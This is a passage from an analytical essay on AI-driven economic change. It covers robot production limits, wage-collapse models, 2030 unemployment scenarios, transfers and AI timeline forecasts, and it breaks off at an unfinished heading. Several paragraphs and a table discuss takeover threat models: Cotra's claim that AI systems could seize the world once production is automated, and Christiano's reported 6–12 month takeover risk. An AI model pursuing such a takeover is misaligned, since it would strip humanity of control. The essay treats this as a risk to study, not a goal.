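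The best robotic systems can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, according to Binder. He thinks that only the control is missing and that the hardware has been good enough for decades, since people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues instead that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. Both expect these problems to be solved. If a $30,000 robot could work around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks, so investors wouldn't hesitate to fund it.

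Manufacturers would still need time to respond. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. Denain and Rivière find that a robot factory makes about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars, so the converted factories would have enough floor space for roughly the bottom of that range. Parts are a tighter limit, because a humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at each joint, and current supplies would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year.

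If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Ten million robots working day and night would work as many hours as about 42 million full-time workers, a little over 1% of the world's workforce. The estimate leaves out robots that help build robots, which could speed up production a great deal after the first few waves. Even so, a breakthrough in robot control in 2027 would not automate most physical work by 2030.

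### Power, chips and minerals

AI data centres use about 1% of electricity, according to 80,000 Hours. If that doubled every year, after seven years they would need more than all the electricity generated today. Generation can't grow that fast. In Binder's model, it takes about four years to double even during an all-out investment boom, then another two to double again. Bayesian Investor expects energy to replace human labour as the main bottleneck after 2030.

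The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries more than 5,000 times the energy humanity uses. The bottleneck is building the solar panels, batteries and power lines to use it, so cheap intelligence helps only as far as it speeds up construction. Binder estimates that an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Chip plants might be slower still. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* had thought that doubling the most advanced chip production every year might be the main bottleneck, but now doubts it would prevent a fast industrial explosion. Skill may limit chip production more than materials do, because much of the industry's knowledge is unwritten.

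Minerals set a looser limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar power would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known and expected deposits hold only about 6.6 billion. Ordinary rock contains thousands of times more than that, but at much lower concentrations, so extracting it would be expensive. Some other metals could cost even more to extract. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1* calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.

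Binder answers such worries by arguing that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth. This argument holds for metals that producers can replace or use sparingly, but not for a metal that is essential to a vital component.

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and natural resources are in fixed supply and receive 5% of income, while technology improves by 1% a year. Full automation would raise its steady growth from about 1.5% a year to 20%, but growth would not keep accelerating. At 20%, the economy would still double in less than four years, so scarce resources of this kind would slow abundance rather than prevent it.

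### Permission to build

A new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries, according to Denain and Rivière. AI can draw up plans and fill in forms in minutes, but it can't make neighbours agree to the factory.

Data centres in the United States already face this kind of local opposition. Residents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, and a better planning application doesn't remove any of those problems.

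Data centres are only a small part of what an industrial explosion would require. Solar farms, mines and robot factories would take up far more land, and voters might face higher prices during the building boom, years before they saw the benefits. Public anger about the early construction could easily delay the rest.

Binder thinks opposition can't stop the explosion, because builders would move to the next state or country, and places that refused would soon be much poorer than places that agreed. Moving works well for data centres and factories, whose products can be shipped or sent elsewhere, but badly for housing, because a cheap house in a distant state doesn't help someone who needs to live near a job or an elderly parent.

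### Which goods could become abundant first?

Tutoring, legal advice, translation and entertainment can be delivered digitally without robots. They could become almost free while people still did nearly all the physical work, provided data centres had enough power to supply them. Cheap digital services would improve many lives, but they wouldn't amount to abundance while other essentials stayed expensive.

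AI can help more with some parts of medicine than others. It can speed up the search for drugs, and a pill is usually cheap to manufacture once someone has discovered it. But experiments on living people take time, and nursing requires physical work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that better health could eventually matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might add little to GDP and still be worth more to most families than a second car. So people could gain a great deal from medical research before robots are common, even if hospital care remained scarce.

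Food is already cheap for most people in rich countries, where machines do much of the farm work. In poor countries, AI advice could help farmers choose seeds and spot diseases, but they would also need fertiliser, machinery, roads and customers with money. Housing would probably become abundant last. Robots could supply the materials and the great deal of skilled physical work it needs, but not the permits or the land in the right places.

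The world is therefore very unlikely to meet the full marker for abundance before machines do much of its physical production, unless it gets there through many decades of ordinary growth. It could still meet the marker before machines do most paid work. Industry employs only about a quarter of the world's workers, and Binder points out that robots could multiply its output without replacing any doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But his calculation assumes AI can already do human cognitive work, so many of those people would keep their jobs only if customers preferred humans, the law protected them or employers were slow to change.

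## Would people lose their work before abundance reaches them?

Someone who loses a job to AI loses the income at once, while abundance might still be a decade or more away. Those years would be harder if wages fell, and wages can collapse even while the economy grows several times faster than it does today.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) split all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each one. Arithmetic needs hardly any, while walking over rough ground, which people find easy, needs a great deal. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks are weak links, because the economy needs some of each.

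Automation then pushes wages both up and down. Machines take over more of the work, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which reduces the value of each extra worker. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with an elasticity of 0.5 and ten units of machinery for each unit of labour.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
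|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple and then fall back to where they started, while output never declines. The fall in wages is complete when machines can do about 91% of tasks, so a few jobs that only people can do wouldn't prevent it.

Building more machines helps workers as long as enough tasks still need people. At 80% automation, doubling the machinery would raise the wage from 3.7 to 7.7. Once machines can do everything, another machine no longer makes a worker more valuable, because it can do the same work. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If people can always do some tasks that machines can't, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to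 how complex human tasks get, wages eventually collapse however much people save.

### Four simulated transitions

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. In the first, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have for a century. In the second, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18% a year. In the third, machines can do everything within five years, and wages collapse after about three.

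The fourth begins with a burst of automation, as might happen if AI quickly learned most office work, but leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough machinery to make labour scarce again.

With the paper's starting values, wages fall to about 36% of their initial level. Everyone in the model keeps working because they accept whatever the market pays. Real people might refuse to work for so little, and minimum-wage laws might stop firms from offering it, so there would probably be some unemployment as well as lower wages.

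The 5 and 20 years are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from a 2023 guess by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Scarce resources could also make the collapse come sooner. If a tenth of income goes to minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation continues at its traditional pace.

A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose nearly all the output it could have had.

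### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to the United States over the next few years. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. The paper divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62% of the workforce, and everyone else. In the paper, AI directly affects only the cognitive group. People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in other occupations, and many take a long time to find it.

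Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from how much AI can do, how much people use it and how much it raises productivity. In the extreme scenario, AI can do tasks making up 50% of all work, and people use it for 60% of those, so it does 30% of all work, or almost half of today's cognitive work. Productivity on those tasks rises 2.2-fold, or 0.8 as a natural logarithm. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.8 and by labour's 60% share of income gives 0.14, close to the 13% rise in total factor productivity that the full model produces. Firms then invest in more equipment, which raises output further.

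| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
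| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice. In the substantial one, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, the American economy grows faster than at any time since the Second World War, and unemployment is higher than its peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

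Even in the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is only 40% higher than in mid-2026, which is far from abundance. If growth then continued at 15.4% a year, output per person would reach five times its 2026 level in about 2038, some eight years after nearly one in five cognitive workers had become unemployed.

Other workers, such as builders and electricians, gain because the model includes no advances in robotics, so physical labour becomes scarce and its pay rises by a third. But growth of 15% a year could hardly continue until 2038 without capable robots, which would compete with these workers. Those who gain most in the first few years could therefore be the next to lose their wages.

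Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and the scenarios barely diverge before 2028. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model leaves out recessions, including the kind in which unemployed people spend less and other workers lose their jobs as a result.

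#### What changes the results

Wages depend heavily on how fast the economy can add capital. If it adds capital slowly, average wages in the extreme scenario end up 9% lower than they would have been without AI, and owners of existing capital earn unusually high returns. If it can add as much capital as firms want at the usual return, average wages end up 30% higher. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model also depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation, but over a longer period.

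Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly employers cut pay. If pay adjusts immediately, it ends up 42% below what it would have been without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay hardly adjusts, 24% are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI. Low unemployment alone would therefore be poor evidence that AI wasn't hurting workers.

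#### What the public expects

The paper also reports an August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults. Respondents estimated what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, how often it will work alone and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. The model's median results using their answers were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and overall unemployment at 4.6%. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic.

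People expected less change in their own jobs. The median cognitive worker thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27% of their own hours, but the same group's answers about a list of sample tasks implied 71%. Workers may know about difficulties in their jobs that outsiders overlook, or they may find it hard to imagine being replaced. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

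### Growth before full automation

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI models a feedback loop between AI investment and economic output. Investors pay for chips and research, which allow AI to do more tasks and companies to run more copies of it. These digital workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in this model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of tasks. Growth is this fast mainly because companies can add digital workers much faster than a country can add human ones.

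They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that investors doubt full automation is possible, AI companies capture only part of the value they create, and workers can't move from automated tasks to other ones. The world economy in the model still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. High growth therefore doesn't require displaced workers to find new jobs.

It doesn't guarantee abundance either. The model's elasticity between tasks is about 0.61, so by the formula for weak links, making 30% of all inputs free and unlimited would raise output only about 1.7-fold. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in three years unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

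GATE's exact figures deserve little trust. Its default settings predict growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely, and imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The model doesn't include the robots that physical work would need, or the years firms take to adopt a technology. But it also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster.

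### Ownership, taxes and transfers

Neither GATE nor Korinek and Suh's model can show some people staying poor amid abundance, because each has a single typical household that owns all the capital and does all the work. When wages collapse, that household's income from capital more than makes up for the loss. Many real households own little besides a home and some savings, so they depend on wages.

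In the extreme scenario for 2030, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls from about 60% to 45% but the economy is 1.32 times as large. The entire gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. A retired couple with a large share portfolio would be much richer, but an accountant who had lost their job and had no savings would be much poorer.

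The country could easily afford to compensate the accountant. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income cognitive workers had lost and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. If growth continued at 15% a year, the economy would double in less than five years, and the same payment would then be about 4.5% of GDP.

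Governments may not compensate workers even if they can afford to. No government has ever compensated people for technological change on this scale. When Chinese imports destroyed jobs in parts of the United States, the people who lost out went mostly uncompensated. Compensation would also be much harder if AI were just good enough to replace people but not much more productive than them. In one such case, where capital expands slowly, making up cognitive workers' losses would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

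The main proposals would either tax the owners of capital or make more people owners. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on the largest capital gains, on returns from AI and on automated labour, according to Business Chief's *Why OpenAI thinks AI Investment Could Reshape the Economy*. OpenAI also wants employers to try a 32-hour week at full pay. The shorter week would help people who still have jobs, but displaced workers would need support from the tax revenue. Governments could also give every citizen a stake in companies or an investment fund, and these stakes would pay out more as capital's share of income grew.

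The timing of transfers matters as much as their generosity. If a country waits until goods are nearly free to start paying them, people who lose their work will have to live on savings and existing benefits until then. Starting when unemployment rises can protect them in the years before abundance arrives.

### Countries that automate later

National taxes do little for people in countries without much AI industry to tax. In 1800, output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and it is now about a twenty-fifth, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The Industrial Revolution eventually reached both countries, but so slowly that the gap is still wider than it was in 1800.

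Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects AI to widen such gaps again at first, even if poor countries follow the same path as rich ones some years later. Ten years of growth at 2% a year raises income by 22%, so being ten years behind is normally a modest disadvantage. At 18% a year, the rate Korinek and Suh found under full automation, ten years of growth raises income about fivefold.

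Poor countries have several reasons to automate later. Farming and mining matter more to them than the office work AI does best, their firms pay more to borrow, and their electricity is less reliable. Low wages also make robots a bad investment. In the foundation's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If machine costs halved every three years and wages didn't change, employers in Lilongwe would have reason to automate about fifteen years after those in Seattle.

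The foundation's central estimate for the delay is ten years. After 25 years, average income in poor and middle-income countries outside China, home to 5.4 billion people, would then be about a fifth of what immediate adoption would have brought. The estimate assumes that robots can do most physical work and that rich countries automate almost everything within about 15 years, which few economists expect. People in these countries would still be better off on average than they are today, but much less so than with immediate adoption.

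The same delay would let many people in poor countries keep their work longer. A farm worker in Malawi might still have a job many years after machines had replaced most workers in Seattle. A call-centre worker in Manila would have less protection, because a foreign client could switch to AI without buying machinery in the Philippines. Some countries could therefore lose their best office jobs well before they received much of the new wealth.

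Cheap imports would help, but people still need money to buy them. Coefficient Giving also considers whether poor countries would catch up quickly afterwards, which would make the gap temporary. It thinks this would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, but it assumes that the gains come mostly from expensive machines.

### New work, human service and falling prices

Optimists point out that earlier waves of automation also created new work. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that from 1947 to 1987, new tasks for American workers appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones. From 1987 to 2017, new tasks appeared only about half as fast as old ones were automated. Their modest scenario assumes that this later rate continues, while their extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which is probably too pessimistic for the next four years. So far, the clearest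 sign of displacement is slower hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, not a general loss of work.

Korinek and Suh are less hopeful about new work in the long run. They think a new job mostly combines small tasks that people already did. Writing instructions for an AI, for example, involves deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines learned all those small tasks, they could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

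People might still prefer other people for some work. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. The occupations they name employ very few people, so the argument depends much more on nursing, teaching, childcare and hospitality. The preference might also weaken. For example, people might find it hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges became clearly fairer.

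The most hopeful argument for people without wages is that falling prices would make even a small pension or benefit buy much more food and medicine. But the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model already accounts for lower prices, because the model measures wages by what they can buy. Workers would also need technology to improve further. In a version of the model where AI also automates research, wages eventually rise along with output.

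With wages at 36% of their old level, technology would have to improve about 2.8-fold to restore them. That would take about eleven years at 10% a year, or about a century at the 1% a year typical of recent history. Cheap goods could therefore make up for lost wages only if progress became much faster, and people who depended on their wages would still need help in the meantime.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

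Concern about this transition has spread well beyond AI companies. In July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham organised a four-sentence statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it on the day of its release. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman, on the left, and Tyler Cowen, on the right, among them.

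The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, causing large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). The emphasis on complementing humans favours keeping people in paid work over compensating them for losing it.

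The statement doesn't propose a tax, a transfer or any other specific policy. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed it but told the newsletter *AI's economic reckoning* that it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. It might be hard to agree on anything more specific, because economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, taken a month before the statement, in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and three a gain.

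## What order do current forecasts imply?

Hardly any forecasters say which of the three events will come first. They give dates for single milestones, usually technical ones, so the reader has to infer an order. Comparing the dates isn't enough, because each is very uncertain and the uncertainties are connected.

### From dates to an order

Suppose a forecaster expects one event in 2032 and another in 2035, with a standard deviation of four years on each date. If the dates are normally distributed, each event has about a two-in-three chance of falling within four years of its expected date. If they are also independent, the gap between them averages three years, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 years, so the event expected first has about a 70% chance of coming first.

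But if both events depend on how quickly AI improves, rapid progress brings both forward and a stall delays both. If the correlation between the dates is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the gap is

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = 4\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, this is only about 2.5 years, and the probability rises to about 0.88. Forecasters can therefore be much surer of the order than of either date. They can also move both dates by several years without changing the order they expect.

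This works only if the shared cause moves both dates by similar amounts. A breakthrough that brought automated research forward by five years and useful robots by one would change the gap. Taking the two dates from different forecasters is also risky, because they may disagree about AI in general and the resulting gap may match neither forecaster's view.

Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

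### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra defines three levels of automation by what would happen to an industry if its people vanished. An industry reaches adequacy when AI could still get some work done without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

No major industry has reached even adequacy by this standard. A modern farm would probably lose well over 90% of its harvest without its machines, but it would lose all of it without people, because tractors don't plant fields by themselves. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner only slows a strong program down.

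Cotra applies the three levels to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production includes chip factories, the machines inside them and the power plants that supply them. In April, she thought AI had probably not yet reached adequacy in AI research. She expected that agents left alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, and she doubted that anyone would notice when AI reached that level, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it.

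She expected research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more year. Counting from April 2026, those dates are roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031.

In her account, production comes later because it depends on what the research produces. In the full post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI built by millions of AI researchers could learn new skills from far less data, including how to mine ore, make chips and control robots. The main job after that would be building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. In Cotra and Lee, she gives better than even odds of self-sufficient AI, which is roughly adequacy in production, within ten years. The gap between adequacy in research and in production could therefore be as long as about eight years, though she thinks it could well be shorter.

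Cotra argues that by the time AI reaches supremacy in production, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. If so, AI systems would have a decisive strategic advantage by then at the latest. A government with a large enough lead in AI might be able to dominate the world long before then.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast from this spring is similar. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raises his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had given AI systems software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. They did well because they could write their own tests and keep correcting mistakes. They were much weaker at tasks that needed judgement,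 and were improving more slowly at them.

An online summary of his post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, puts his median date for parity in AI research at early 2031, and for parity in the whole AI supply chain and in conflict at late 2034. The second milestone is one of the few in any forecast that concerns fighting.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has a more detailed model of how AI might take over AI research, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The group forecasts when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, then adjusting for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development.

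Automated coding alone doesn't make research very fast, because experiments still need chips. So the next stage depends on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, the group calls it a superhuman AI researcher, and human researchers become obsolete.

The last stage is a feedback loop, which accelerates without more chips only if AI's research judgment improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Some simulations go from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration dies out and further progress requires more computing power.

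An intermediate milestone in the model is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the milestone closest to mass automation, but the group calculates it only very roughly, from AI's research ability, and it describes what AI can do rather than how widely it is used.

The model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, so it can't show how much ordinary work AI would be doing when superintelligence arrived. Lifland thinks these kinds of automation could speed up the later stages considerably. Mainly for that reason, he puts the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, while the model gives 43%. AI 2027 does cover the wider economy, but as a story. In Lifland's summary of it on AXRP, an intelligence explosion happens in 2027 and an industrial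 explosion in 2028.

#### A year of revisions

The group has changed its dates four times in twelve months. In December 2025, it forecast full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because it now expected AI to help less before then. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, faster than the five and a half months the two had assumed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from reliably completing tasks that take a person three years to reliably completing tasks that take one year.

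In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 if their speed without AI is counted as 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and would have to reach 19, making programmers 20 times as fast. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. With the three-and-a-half-month doubling time that the AI Futures Project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

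All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. It also clarified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a government slowing them down wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed these forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks one will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

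Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate. The typical simulation among these may overestimate AI's research taste, since it has AI already matching the median human researcher in September 2026.

The revision also relies heavily on a single assessment of one company, and much of the evidence is still secret. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible, but he thinks many of them should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

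### A simpler model

The AI Futures Project's original model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa's alternative, published by METR in February as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight. It leaves out research taste and full automation of research. If AI can do a fraction $f$ of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their work goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. Automating half of the tasks makes it twice as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

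Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026. In the model, that share rises along an S-shaped curve as software improves and companies add computing power. The median simulation passes 99% in 2032, and by 2035 most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output, even though people still do some of the work. Kwa suspects any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

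Later evidence allows a rough test of this model. If AI has made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimated in July, then $f$ is 60%. With the middle of his assumed ranges, the model would reach 60% in about January 2027, so progress would be slightly ahead of schedule. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, $f$ is already 90%, which the model wouldn't reach until about the start of 2029 with the same settings. Much of the difference between 2032 and the newest forecasts depends on which estimate of the labour gain is correct.

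### Forecasters outside the field

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports far later dates from a broader panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026. The panel was asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

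This milestone is close to top-expert-dominating AI, which Lifland and colleagues think has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The wording accounts for a little of the difference, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the panel's milestone. The panel also answered before METR's assessment. But neither explains a gap of about twenty years. The panel's dates are also conditional on the milestone happening this century, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be.

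Survey results also depend on phrasing. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

### How much the physical world slows things down

The groups' dates for superhuman AI researchers differ mostly because they disagree about how strongly AI research feeds back on itself. Dates for production depend separately on how long AGI would take to transform the real world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI now expect AGI soon but think this transformation will take a very long time.

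She suggests a question to locate the disagreement. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft in 2028, how many years of progress, at the old pace, would those fields then make in one calendar year? One person could answer "two" and another "fifty" even if they agree completely about when AGI will arrive.

Timothy B. Lee's answer would be low because of his experience with delivery robots. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he saw small wheeled robots delivering lunch on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They needed no obvious breakthrough, and the company behind them has grown a lot, but most places still don't have them. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to a hundred million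 cheap, repairable robots. Until then, a simpler machine that does 90% of a job alongside a human worker will often be the better purchase.

Cotra would rather extrapolate production once people agree that the robots are good enough. Output was about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. It would reach 100 million a year in about 2032 if it kept doubling every six months, or in about 2038 if it doubled once a year. Denain and Rivière warn that fast doubling is much easier at a few hundred units than at half a million, though they think investment in automated factories could keep the trend going if robots become useful.

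Arvind Narayanan's objection applies to office work as well. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits the speed of progress however capable the models are. If he is right, research alone might not produce top-expert-dominating AI, because part of the expertise would come from deployment.

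### Which event does each forecast date?

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI makes human AI researchers obsolete | Probably 2027 | Decisive advantage, through a lead in AI |
| Cotra, April 2026 | Parity in AI research | About 2030 | Decisive advantage, through a lead in AI |
| METR, February 2026 | AI can do 99% of AI research | 2032 | Decisive advantage, through a lead in AI |
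| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Mass automation of office work, as a capability |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047–2050 | Mass automation of office work, as a capability |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Probably within ten years | Abundance, and an AI takeover that doesn't rely on people |
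| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median of fifty years | Abundance, and an AI takeover that doesn't rely on people |

None of these forecasts gives a date for abundance, for when most people will have lost their paid work, or for the ability to disarm every rival. The economic scenarios for 2030 come closer to dating the loss of work, but they have no probabilities attached. Most published dates are for when an AI will have particular abilities, which is one of six events that Mowshowitz says people mean by "timelines". The others include an effect on the physical world, the point of no return and a visible takeover.

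The AI Futures Project extrapolates revenue, an economic measure. In December 2025, the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and this was growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold to $100 trillion, about the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but admits that growth in every earlier technology sector eventually levelled off.

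In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano predicted that the economy would visibly speed up before an AI takeover. But according to Mowshowitz, he said in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon would almost certainly come before a four-year doubling of world output. Christiano is describing a risk, not necessarily what he most expects, but he no longer seems to think a long economic boom has to come first.

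Forecasters agree more on the order of events than on the dates. Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI 2027 scenario all place the automation of AI research before that of most physical production, by about a year to several years. Their estimates for the two are probably strongly correlated, since better AI designs and runs the robots in all three forecasts. But the agreement is about milestones, and one company having a superhuman AI researcher would not in itself amount to a decisive strategic advantage or mass automation.

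### Who has forecast well so far?

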